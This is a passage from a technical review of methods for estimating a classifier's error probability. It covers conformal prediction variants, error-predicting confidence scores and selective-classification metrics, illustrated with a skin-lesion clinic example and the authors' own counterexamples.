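Ghandwani and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets. They used 20% of each validation set for calibration, from 1,225 images for Flowers-102 to 10,000 for ImageNet, and the rest for testing. On the three smaller datasets they trained both convolutional networks and tree-based models such as random forests. For ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, they used only pre-trained networks.

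They compared InvCP with the raw top-class probability, Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression. Their methods section describes temperature scaling, so the results labelled as Platt scaling may come from either method. For each method, they subtracted the error rate on the test set from the estimated error rate and averaged the difference over 100 random splits. They counted a method as conservative if this average was zero or more, but such a method can still underestimate the error rate in many individual splits.

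No method was best in every experiment. On CIFAR-100, InvCP was about as accurate as the calibration methods and slightly better than Platt scaling for all the convolutional networks. It gave the best results for the tree-based models on CIFAR-10 and for several models on Flowers-102. On ImageNet, InvCP was conservative but inaccurate, and histogram binning was best for three of the five networks. Histogram binning was also best for two of the three networks on Places365, where InvCP was conservative and again better than Platt scaling. Isotonic regression was often accurate, but its estimates were usually too low.

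The amount of calibration data mattered less for InvCP than for some of the other methods. On Places365, InvCP's deviation barely changed, while isotonic regression was half as accurate with 2,500 calibration cases as with 7,500, and histogram binning stopped being conservative when there were few cases.

Ghandwani and colleagues conclude that InvCP works best with relatively few classes and can be overly conservative with many. They call for a theoretical study to explain this. The formulas suggest a different explanation.

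### Why the estimate stays near or above one half

The following derivation does not appear in the paper. We based it on the printed formulas and have not examined the paper's code.

Since γ(x) is the position of the first calibration score that reaches the top-class probability of x, there are n + 1 − γ(x) scores at or above it. Therefore

α(x) = (number of calibration scores at or above the top-class probability of x)/(n + 1).

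Each calibration case's score is a sum that starts with the case's top-class probability. The score equals this probability if the prediction was right and is normally higher if it was wrong. So α(x) counts every calibration case in which the classifier was at least as confident as it is about x, and may count others.

If we draw one calibration case and one new input at random, the calibration case has the same or higher confidence at least half of the time, by symmetry. Averaging over all n calibration cases gives

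expected estimate ≥ n/[2(n + 1)].

For n = 2,000 this is 49.98%, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Suppose, for example, that a flawless classifier has four calibration cases with confidences 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, which are also their scores. A new input with confidence 0.75 has two scores above it, so α(x) = 2/5, or 40%. A new input is equally likely to fall into any of the five gaps below, between and above the four scores, where α(x) is 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The average is 40%, which is the limit for n = 4.

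Ties in confidence raise the limit. In the running example, all photographs in a group have the same confidence, so α(x) is at least 60% in group A, 85% in group B and 100% in group C. The estimated error rate for the clinic would be at least 72%, but the real rate is 12.4%.

Tibshirani and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a hypothesis test of whether the new input, paired with class y, looks like the calibration cases. The p-value of y is the share of cases, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one, and the conformal set contains every class whose p-value is above α. InvCP's α(x) is the p-value of the predicted class, apart from a term of 1/(n + 1). For a flawless classifier, the hypothesis being tested is always true, so without ties the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average is about one half, which only means that the scores are typical.

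Changing the score doesn't remove the limit. Ghandwani and colleagues also tried one minus the probability of the class and found it worse. That score reverses the ranking, so the predictions with the highest confidence receive the highest α(x).

The limit makes InvCP conservative, in expectation, for practically any classifier that is right more than half of the time, but not always for worse ones. Suppose half of all lesions get probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the other half get 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the true class always has the second-highest probability. The calibration scores are then 0.96 and 0.80, in equal numbers. Half of the scores reach 0.90 and all reach 0.50, so the estimate is about 75%, although the classifier is always wrong. Ghandwani and colleagues left open whether their method is always conservative, and this example shows that it isn't.

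### Comparing the derivation with the results

The paper lists each model's accuracy, so we can calculate the minimum amount by which InvCP should exceed the real error rate. The table covers the convolutional networks and uses 50% as the limit.

| Dataset | Classes | Error rates | Smallest possible overestimate | Reported result for InvCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12–15% | 35–38 points | Conservative, not the most accurate |
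| ImageNet | 1,000 | 23–31% | 19–27 points | Conservative, inaccurate |
| Places365 | 365 | 46–53% | 0–4 points | Conservative, better than Platt scaling |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 49–56% | 0–1 point | Close to the best |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 56–69% | None | Good overall |

InvCP did well where the networks were wrong about half the time or more, because an estimate of at least 50% can be accurate there. The tree-based models fit this pattern too, with error rates from 46% to 98%. The number of classes may matter only because the ImageNet networks happened to be more accurate than those for the other large datasets. However, a high error rate doesn't ensure a good estimate, because wrong predictions in the calibration set have higher scores and push the estimate further above 50%.

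Ghandwani and colleagues write that InvCP did substantially better than the raw top-class probability for the CIFAR-10 networks, which doesn't fit the printed formulas. By those formulas, InvCP's estimated error rate should be at least 35 points too high. The estimate from the raw probability can't be more than 15 points too low, because it can't fall below zero. To be further off than InvCP, it would have to be above 50%. Networks that are right about 86% of the time would then need an average confidence below 0.5, which is very unlikely if they were trained in the usual way.

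The experiments may have used a randomised score instead of the printed one, adding only a random fraction of the last class's probability to the sum. This variant is common, and *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu et al., 2026) uses a score based on it. If a classifier is never wrong and always has confidence 0.98, its randomised calibration scores are spread between 0 and 0.98. Almost none of them reaches 0.98, so the estimated error rate is close to zero, as it should be.

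If the class probabilities are exactly right, the randomised scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 16% of the scores are above 0.84, and 16% is the correct error probability for an input with confidence 0.84. The variant is less reliable when the confidence is wrong. For the invented clinic it gives about 10.5%, assuming that the other classes occur in proportion to their stated probabilities whenever the classifier is wrong. This is closer to 12.4% than the raw 8.2% is, but it is not conservative.

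### The missing comparison with a plain count

InvCP compares the scores of the calibration cases with the confidences of other inputs. If we instead compare each score with the top-class probability of the same case, the score is higher exactly when the prediction is wrong (as long as no probability is zero). The share of cases with a higher score is therefore the error rate on the calibration cases.

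Ghandwani and colleagues don't include the classifier's error rate on the calibration set among the competing methods, though it would have been hard to beat. This estimate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points with 2,000 calibration cases and an error rate of 14%, and 0.4 points with 10,000 cases and an error rate of 25%. Since the calibration and test cases are split at random from the same set, its average deviation from the test error rate over many splits would be close to zero.

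The count would be too low in about half of the splits. A user who wants a conservative estimate can use a binomial upper bound, which is about 25.7% for 2,500 errors in 10,000 cases. The success of histogram binning on ImageNet is also less surprising, because when it is applied to the confidence in the predicted class, it counts the errors in each bin and adjusts only for how many test inputs fall into each.

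### The regression version

Ghandwani and colleagues adapted InvCP from a method that Singh and colleagues developed for models that predict a number. In that setting, a failure is an error larger than a tolerance τ(x). For each input, Singh and colleagues find the largest conformal interval around the prediction that fits within the tolerance. Its miss rate is roughly the share of calibration errors larger than τ(x). They average these miss rates over many inputs and present a proof that, for split conformal prediction, the expected average is never lower than the true failure rate.

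This counterexample, again our own, shows that the theorem is false when the tolerance varies. Suppose half the inputs have errors near 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, and the other half have errors near 0.1 and a tolerance of 2. The model fails on all inputs of the first kind and none of the second, so the true failure rate is 50%. Half the calibration errors exceed 0.5 and none exceed 2, so the miss rates for the two kinds are about 50% and 0%. The estimate is their average, about 25%.

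The proof goes wrong when it replaces the individual miss rates with their average. The interval found for each input fits within that input's tolerance, but an interval built with the average miss rate may not. In the example, the interval for a miss rate of 25% extends about 1 to either side of the prediction and contains the true value 75% of the time. The tolerance contains the true value only 50% of the time, but the proof assumes it does so at least 75% of the time. The proof applies a guarantee for a fixed miss rate to miss rates that vary between inputs, a mistake similar to the one Singh and colleagues found in JAW.

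If we swap the two tolerances, the model never fails, but the estimate is still 25%. The estimate can therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on whether the tolerance is tight where the errors are large. This problem disappears when the tolerance is the same for all inputs. Singh and colleagues show that their estimate then reduces to the number of calibration failures divided by n + 1, which is almost the observed failure rate.

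Their simulations did not reveal the problem. With a fixed tolerance of 10, the average estimates were conservative for four types of model and for datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases. They got similar results with a tolerance of 17.5% of the prediction. But the random noise in the simulated data had the same spread for every input, so the simulations didn't test tight tolerances on unusually noisy inputs. An engineer who wants to know how often a dose prediction is off by more than 10% can avoid the problem by checking each calibration case against its own tolerance and counting the failures.

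### Backward conformal prediction

More recent methods also estimate the miss rate of a set the user has already chosen, but they compare scores differently. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) lets the user limit the size of each set, for example to one class. It divides the new case's score by the average of all n + 1 scores. This ratio is an e-value, which means it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1.

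Suppose the reported miss rate for an input is α̂, and the set is built so that it misses the true class only if the e-value is at least 1/α̂. Let M be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Then M/α̂ can never be larger than the e-value, so

E[M/α̂] ≤ 1.

This still holds if α̂ depends on the input and on the calibration data, which ordinary conformal prediction does not allow. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same property to train a rule for choosing a miss rate for each input.

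Su and colleagues give a simple formula for the reported rate. If s is a score such as −ln p, where p is the probability of the class, and q(x) is the score of the most probable class left out of the set, then

α̂(x) = [s₁ + … + sₙ + q(x)]/[(n + 1) q(x)].

For a large calibration set, this is roughly the average score divided by q(x). If the average is 0.40, then for the lesion with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the most probable class left out is mole, with a score of 1.61, so the estimated error probability is 25%. For a lesion with probabilities 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the estimate is just under 10%.

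The guarantee limits the average ratio of misses to reported rates, so the true error rate can still exceed the average reported rate. Suppose the method reports an error rate of 80% for half of the inputs, and the classifier is wrong on all of them. For the other half, the method reports 20%, and the classifier is wrong on 15%. The ratios are 1.25 and 0.75, so their average is 1 and the guarantee holds. But the average reported rate is 50%, while the true error rate is 57.5%. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the step from ratios to averages is only an approximation, which works when α̂ varies little.

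In their tests on CIFAR-10, with a network that classified 91.1% of test images correctly, the average reported error rate was never too low. Su and colleagues tested the approach on a radio receiver identifying which of four frequency bands contained interference. The average ratio stayed at or below 1 in all settings, but it often exceeded 1 for the error rates implied by the model's own confidence. With a suitable score, the two approaches had similar Brier scores.

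Su and colleagues also test a refinement that sets the score to zero for every calibration case whose set contains the true class. For one-class sets, only the wrong predictions remain in the sum, each with a weight of q(xᵢ)/q(x). If q is the same for all inputs, the estimate becomes (errors + 1)/(n + 1), which is 12.4% for the clinic. Gauthier and colleagues note that counting the misses is enough when the set size is fixed and the cases are independent.

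### The case for binomial bounds

Coppola and Mazo argue that conformal prediction is the wrong tool for estimating how often a yes-or-no event, such as a classification error, occurs. They examine a variant called training-conditional conformal prediction. It guarantees that the prediction sets reach a stated coverage with at least a stated probability over the draw of the calibration cases.

The main example has only two calibration cases. Applied to a classifier, the method predicts whether the next answer will be right. With suitable settings, the predicted set is {right, wrong} if the classifier got both cases wrong and {right} otherwise. The theorem then guarantees that the set's coverage will be at least 10% in at least 81% of calibration draws.

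Suppose the true error rate is 95%. The set {right} then has a coverage of only 5%, which is too low. When both calibration cases are wrong, which happens in 90% of draws, the method returns {right, wrong}, which has a coverage of 100%. The theorem therefore holds only because the method returns this useless set often enough.

Now suppose one calibration case is right and one is wrong, so the set is {right}. The true error rate is 95%, so Coppola and Mazo object to concluding with 81% confidence that it is at most 90%, because that conclusion will be false every time the set is {right}. They reject three papers that used this kind of reasoning to certify the safety of control systems, and recommend binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson.

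Their recommendation is sound, but we think the example proves less than they claim. Any confidence bound is wrong for some samples. If we read {right, wrong} as "the error rate is at most 100%", the procedure's statement is true in 90% of draws here, and in at least 81% whatever the true rate is. With one error in two cases, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 81% confidence is also 90%.

In practice, the conformal theorem requires the user to fix the settings before seeing the calibration results, while the Clopper–Pearson method gives a valid bound for any observed count. Coppola and Mazo point out that one of the three papers did not meet the conformal theorem's requirement. For a clinic that wants to know how often its classifier is wrong, Clopper–Pearson is simpler and safer.

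### What conformal sets are good for

Conformal sets are useful when the user can act on more than one class. A doctor who receives {mole, wart} may be able to send the patient home, but {melanoma, mole} calls for a biopsy. The clinic can choose how often the sets may miss the true class, and the size of each set roughly indicates how hard the photograph is to classify.

The error rate among sets that contain a single class can differ from the chosen miss rate. Suppose a clinic asks for 90% coverage, and 80% of photographs get a single class while the rest get all classes. The sets with all classes always include the right one, so all the misses are among the single-class sets, and up to 12.5% of those can be wrong. To find their error rate, the clinic has to count the errors among them.

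Conformal methods also help users who want to look at the calibration results before choosing the size of their sets. An ordinary binomial bound is then invalid, as it is after picking the best of several models. Su and colleagues describe a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. In its simplest form, it adds √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)] to the observed miss rate, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With 2,000 cases and δ = 5%, this adds 3.0 percentage points. If the chosen sets missed the true class in 12.4% of cases, the upper bound would be 15.4%, compared with 13.7% for the ordinary binomial bound.

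None of these guarantees applies to a particular photograph. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests training a second model to estimate the probability that an input's prediction set contains the true class. When the set has only one class, this estimates the probability that the classifier is right. The second model can use information in the photograph that the top-class probability leaves out.

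## Finding errors that the top-class probability misses

Two photographs can have the same top-class probability but very different risks of being misclassified, like the phone and dermatoscope images in group B. To tell them apart, the clinic needs another confidence score, which is any number meant to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. It need not be a probability. Researchers have computed such scores from the other class probabilities, from a second model that learns to predict errors, from the distance to training cases, and from disagreement between networks.

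### Scores from the full list of class probabilities

The extra signals that need the least computation use numbers the classifier already produces. The margin is the largest class probability minus the second largest. The entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is 0 if one class has probability 1 and highest if all classes are equally likely. *DOCTOR* (2021) introduced a third score, which *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes as based on the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_k². This is the probability that two classes drawn independently from the class probabilities differ. A small margin, a high entropy or a high impurity is a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

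The table compares two lesions with the same top-class probability.

| Class probabilities | Margin | Entropy | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.510 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.625 |

The first lesion looks riskier by its margin, and the second by the other two scores. If the class probabilities are exactly right, both predictions have a 50% chance of being wrong, which the top-class probability already tells us. These three scores can help only if the class probabilities are wrong in some consistent way, for example if the true class is the second choice more often than its probability implies.

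With two classes, all three scores rank inputs exactly as the top-class probability does. With more classes, the impurity still adds little to the top-class probability for confident predictions. At a top-class probability of 0.98, the impurity is 0.0392 if the remaining 0.02 belongs to one class and 0.0394 if two classes share it equally.

Capelli and colleagues also describe Rel-U, which uses right and wrong predictions on labelled cases to learn how much weight to give each pair of classes. If the classifier often confuses melanoma with mole but rarely with wart, a photograph whose probability is split between melanoma and mole gets a worse score than one with the same split between melanoma and wart.

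### A second model that predicts errors

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) introduced ConfidNet, a small network that takes the image features computed by the classifier and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The classifier stays fixed, so its predictions don't change. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve it.

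ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a melanoma a probability of 0.98 for mole and 0.01 for melanoma. The top-class probability is 0.98, but ConfidNet's training target is 0.01. The true class of a new photograph is unknown, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the features.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TCPα* that a right and a wrong prediction can have the same target. If the class probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the first class is true, the prediction is right and the target is 0.40. If they are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 and the second class is true, the prediction is wrong and the target is again 0.40. With K classes, this overlap runs from 1/K to 1/2, so it widens as classes are added.

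Dividing the target by the top-class probability sets it to 1 for every correct prediction. But a narrow error, where the true class has 0.49 and the predicted class 0.50, then gets 0.98. Singh, Singh and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the denominator for errors only:

target = p_true/(p_top + p_true + α), with α ≥ 0.

The narrow error now gets 0.49 or less, and no error can reach 1/[2(1 + α)]. As α grows, the targets for errors approach 0, which leaves a target of 1 for right predictions and 0 for wrong ones. A model that minimises the squared error on this target estimates the probability that the prediction is right, given the features, whereas the other targets produce scores that still need converting into that probability.

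An accurate classifier makes few errors for a second model to learn from, especially on its own training cases. The clinic has 248 errors in its hold-out set, and it can't test the second model on any that it uses for training. Training the second model to predict the true-class probability helps because this probability also varies among correct predictions, so the model can learn more from them.

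Singh, Singh and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that identifies the raga, the melodic framework of a performance, in recordings of Indian classical music. Rejecting the 8% of predictions with the lowest scores raised the macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, from 0.89 to 0.98. On recordings from a different collection, the scores worked well again after the researchers retrained the second model on labels for 5% of the new recordings.

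### Distance to the training cases

A prediction of melanoma is less convincing if the photograph doesn't resemble the melanomas in the training data. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed the trust score, which measures how well the prediction agrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They remove outliers from the training data, then divide the distance from the photograph to the nearest case of any other class by the distance to the nearest case of the predicted class.

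If a photograph is at distance 2 from the nearest melanoma and 6 from the nearest mole, and the classifier predicts melanoma, the trust score is 6/2 = 3. If the distances are 5 and 4, the score is 4/5 = 0.8, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would choose mole. Because the score is a ratio, a photograph at distances 20 and 60 also gets 3, even though it resembles nothing in the training data.

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trains a model on both the class probabilities and the photograph's similarity to its nearest training cases in each class.

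Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, looks for information that the top-class probability doesn't already contain. It works in five steps:

1. Collect the internal features of all training images that the classifier got right.
2. Remove the 512 directions in which these features vary most, since they mainly separate the classes and the top-class probability already reflects them.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from what remains of its features to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
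4. Express this distance as s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that are further away, and the top-class probability as s_m, the share with the same or lower confidence.
5. Combine the two as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, choosing the weight w on labelled validation images.

Suppose two photographs both have a top-class probability of 0.98, with s_m = 0.60. One is typical, with s_r = 0.70, and the other is very unusual, with s_r = 0.02. With w = 0.9, their scores are −0.50 and −0.85. CANARY gives the unusual photograph about the same score as a typical one with s_m = 0.40. Most of the weight is still on the confidence, so a typical photograph would rank below the unusual one only if the classifier were fairly unsure how to label it.

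### Disagreement among several networks

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed training several networks and combining their class probabilities. The networks have the same design but start from different random parameters, so they can make different mistakes.

If five networks each give melanoma a probability of 0.70, the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is zero. If three give it 0.98 and two give it 0.28, the average is again 0.70, but the standard deviation is 0.34. A user can rank predictions by the average, the standard deviation, or both. However, the networks learn from the same photographs and labels, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

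Five networks take about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout takes less, because it runs a single network many times and switches off a random part of it each time. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) instead combines versions of a single network saved at different points during training.

Replacing the classifier with the average of five networks changes the predicted classes, so the user has to count the errors again. The user can avoid this by keeping the original classifier's predictions and using the other networks only to provide a score.

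Disagreement between different kinds of data can also help identify errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that recognise human actions from video and a second signal describing motion. The combined prediction sometimes had lower confidence than the prediction from one signal alone, and this was much more common among wrong predictions than right ones on all four of the paper's datasets.

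### From a score to an error probability

Few of these scores are probabilities, but we can convert any of them with the methods used earlier to correct the confidence. The clinic computes the score s for its hold-out photographs, records which predictions were wrong, and fits, for example, the function σ from Platt scaling:

P(wrong | s) = σ(a·s + b).

To use several signals, the clinic adds one coefficient to the conversion for each. A signal that indicated the type of camera, for instance, would separate the photographs in group B with a 2% error rate from those with a 30% error rate. The clinic must fit the conversion on photographs that it did not use to train the score, and keep others to check the result.

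A CANARY s_r of 0.02 means that only 2% of correctly classified images are further from the training images, not that the prediction has a 98% chance of being wrong. Suppose 2% of the clinic's 1,752 correct predictions and 20% of its 248 errors are at least this far from the training images. That makes about 35 correct and 50 wrong predictions, so the error probability in this group is 59%.

Extra signals don't change the overall error rate on the hold-out set. Because the formula includes the constant b, the fitted error probabilities average exactly 12.4% on the photographs used for fitting, whichever signals the clinic uses. With better signals, the formula distributes the same expected number of errors more accurately among the photographs.

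### Measuring how well a score ranks predictions

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

In the running example, there are 1,752 × 248 = 434,496 pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. The correct prediction has higher confidence in 280,800 pairs, and the two are tied in 110,496. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (280,800 + 55,248)/434,496 = 0.77. With 248 errors, its standard error is about 0.015.

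The AUROC doesn't measure how many errors the classifier makes. Suppose a worse version of the classifier got all 300 photographs in group C wrong and nothing else changed. The error rate would rise from 12.4% to 21.4%, but the AUROC would also rise, from 0.77 to 0.90, because the additional errors are easy to detect. For this reason, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, warn against using the AUROC to compare methods that change the classifier.

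Another approach is to accept only predictions whose score is at or above a threshold, then measure the share of inputs accepted (the acceptance rate) and the error rate among them. If the clinic accepts only group A, it accepts 60% of the photographs, and 4% of those are wrong. If it accepts groups A and B, it accepts 85%, and 7.5% of those are wrong (128 of 1,700). If it accepts every photograph, 12.4% are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) extends the error rate among accepted inputs to any loss, so a missed melanoma could count more than a false alarm.

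The risk–coverage curve plots the error among accepted inputs against the acceptance rate. The area under it (AURC) is the average error over all acceptance rates. Even a score that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes mistakes, because high acceptance rates include some wrong predictions. The excess AURC subtracts the AURC of this ideal score.

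Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. An error's contribution to the AURC is proportional to −ln r, where r is its position in the ranking, from 0 for the most confident prediction to 1 for the least. An error at r = 0.01 therefore counts 6.6 times as much as one at r = 0.5.

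They propose to average the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. With groups A and B accepted, this share is 6.4% (128 out of 2,000) instead of 7.5%. The resulting measure is called the AUGRC, and in it the error at r = 0.01 counts only twice as much as the one in the middle. If e is the overall error rate,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · e(1 − e) + e²/2.

In a benchmark with 13 confidence scores, switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. Traub and colleagues still recommend reporting the error rate among accepted inputs to tell a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong.

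The next table applies these measures to the clinic. In the third row, the clinic also knows the type of camera for group B and ranks the photographs by their estimated error probability.

| Ranking | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 12.4% | 11.6 points | 6.2% |
| Confidence only | 0.77 | 5.4% | 4.6 points | 3.2% |
| Confidence and camera type | 0.81 | 4.4% | 3.6 points | 2.9% |
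| Ideal | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0 | 0.8% |

How much the camera type helps depends on the acceptance rate. If the clinic accepts 72.5% of the photographs, using the camera type lowers the error among them from 6.1% to 3.7%. If it accepts 85%, the error stays at 7.5%, because the clinic accepts all of groups A and B with or without the camera type. A better average across acceptance rates therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement at the rate a user has chosen.

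### How much the extra signals help

Until 2022, researchers tested many of these methods in separate fields, each of which used its own measures and compared different methods. Jaeger and colleagues compared them on the same tasks, including tissue images, photographs of wild animals and standard image collections. They also tested the methods on images with added noise and blur, and on subtypes and classes missing from the training data. The methods included entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet and several scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. None was consistently better than the plain top-class probability, which performed best overall.

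Part of the explanation is that earlier studies measured how well detectors tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Under that measure, a detector is right to flag an unusual photograph even if the classifier labels it correctly, and right to pass a familiar one even if the classifier gets it wrong.

More recent results for scores computed from the classifier's output are similar. Liu and colleagues compared five such scores on their four action-recognition datasets. The top-class probability had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.89, and entropy and DOCTOR were within 0.005 of that on every dataset. Two scores that use the size of the logits, which the softmax partly removes, had AUROCs 0.026 to 0.072 lower than the top-class probability on three datasets and slightly higher on the fourth.

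Distance scores have produced more contradictory results. Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score consistently identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence. In Shin and Kim's tests, the trust score's AUROC matched or exceeded that of the top-class probability in only 17 of 385 conditions, and in the worst case it was 0.13 lower.

Those 385 conditions come from five ImageNet classifiers, each tested on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. CANARY matched or improved on the top-class probability in 382 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. It had the lowest excess AURC of the 20 methods in 308 conditions. The table gives averages over the 77 image sets for three of the classifiers.

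| Classifier | AUROC, top-class probability | AUROC, CANARY | Reduction in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.02 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.10 points |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.20 points |

The improvement is reliable but small. Even for EfficientNet, it amounts to two fewer undetected errors per 1,000 images, averaged over all acceptance rates. The count of 382 also overstates the independent evidence, because 75 of the 77 sets contain the same photographs, each set with one of 15 kinds of corruption at one of five strengths.

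Shin and Kim found larger gains where the top-class probability ranked predictions less well. They checked this with two versions of the same vision transformer that differed only in the last stage of training. The average gain in AUROC was 0.0042 for the version with the weaker baseline and 0.0008 for the other. A clinic can therefore roughly estimate the likely benefit from the AUROC of its classifier's top-class probability.

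Their experiments also show why a signal that works well alone may add little to the top-class probability. The distance score had an AUROC 0.056 higher when it compared an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images. Once they combined the score with the top-class probability, this advantage shrank to about 0.002, because the probability already contained most of the information. Comparing with the predicted class still helped on the most unusual images.

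CANARY can't detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. A melanoma that closely resembles a harmless mole would get both a good distance score and high confidence, so tuning the weight wouldn't reveal the error.

Another method keeps two scores separate and requires a prediction to pass a threshold on each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, used one score for unfamiliar inputs and another for likely errors. This helped a lot when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar. They measured performance using the best pair of thresholds, chosen after the fact, so two scores can never do worse than one. A user has to choose the thresholds in advance and may gain less.

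### An example of weak evidence

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. The method treats the values inside a network as a signal, breaks them down into frequencies and other features, and trains a second network to recognise errors. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 79.0%, against 50.5% for the top-class probability.

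The average comes from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% (no better than guessing) and 96.2%. The standard deviation is 25.3 points, so the standard error of the mean is 14.6 points. With so few runs, the usual 95% interval would extend from 16% to 142%, although AUROC can't exceed 100%. Arunan acknowledges this instability and suggests training several detectors and combining them.

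The weak baseline is another reason for doubt. The classifier was right on 94% of images, yet its top-class probability supposedly had an AUROC near 0.5, which means it barely separated errors from correct predictions. In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Shin and Kim, the top-class probability had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.89 on harder tasks. The much lower value here suggests a fault in the set-up, which would make the comparison meaningless.

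Arunan also trained and tested the detector on errors from the validation set, without describing how the two sets of errors were kept apart. If they overlapped, the detector could have memorised some of the answers, giving it an unfair advantage over the top-class probability.

Finally, the experiments don't support the proposed explanation. The main frequency measure was only 1.9% higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. The paper gives this difference as 0.16 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed, this measure alone would have an AUROC of about 55%. In the one run where Arunan tested removing the frequency analysis from the detector, the AUROC rose from 90.9% to 95.8%.

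### What keeps a classifier from the ideal curve

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the gap between the ideal curve and the real one. At an acceptance rate of 85%, a perfect ranking would leave the clinic with no errors, since 87.6% of its predictions are right. The real error rate is 7.5%, so the gap is 7.5 percentage points. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the gap equals the excess AURC.

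They attribute the gap to five sources: labels that the input doesn't determine, a classifier too simple for the task, a poor ranking, chance variation in a finite test set, and practical problems such as incomplete training or changed inputs. The first can make the ideal unattainable. If every photograph in a clinic carried the same 12.4% risk, no score could reduce the error among accepted photographs.

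Rabanser and Papernot state a bound for two classes in which the first three sources add up to at least the true gap, but the printed formula needs a correction. Suppose the answer is "yes" for a random 10% of inputs, and the classifier always predicts "yes". If we accept a tenth of the inputs, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 10%. The gap is 90 points, but the three printed terms add up to only 10. The term for a weak classifier uses the difference between the classifier's accuracy and the probability of "yes". It should use the difference between the classifier's accuracy and the best attainable accuracy, which is 90%. The term then becomes 80 points and the sum becomes 90. The experiments measure the gap directly, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

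In those experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and images that human labellers disagreed about widened the gap. Rabanser and Papernot also compared ways of computing confidence on CIFAR-100 for three types of network. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap, because it hardly alters the ranking of images by confidence. Averaging five networks reduced the gap the most.

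They also describe a test of whether the ranking can be improved, based on a result by Gollakota and colleagues. The test is to train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If it does better than the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information about errors that the confidence leaves out. If no such model does better, the confidence is already close to multicalibrated, and another score based on the same features is unlikely to help. The test takes little compute, so a clinic could run it before committing to five networks, although the second model can also fail because it had too few errors to learn from.

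The gap between the curve and the ideal grew with stronger corruption of CIFAR-10 images, and also on tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied any training data. Rejecting the least confident predictions then removed fewer of the errors, so a threshold that leaves 4% errors on the clinic's old photographs may leave more on new ones.

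## Estimating errors when the inputs have changed

The estimates so far assume that new inputs come from the same source as the hold-out set. At a clinic, this assumption eventually fails because staff buy new cameras, patients arrive from other regions, and doctors revise their diagnostic criteria. How the clinic should correct its error estimate depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

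In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but each input keeps the same class probabilities. For example, the clinic's nurses may start taking more images with their phones and fewer with the dermatoscope, but a phone image with a given appearance is as likely to show a melanoma as before.

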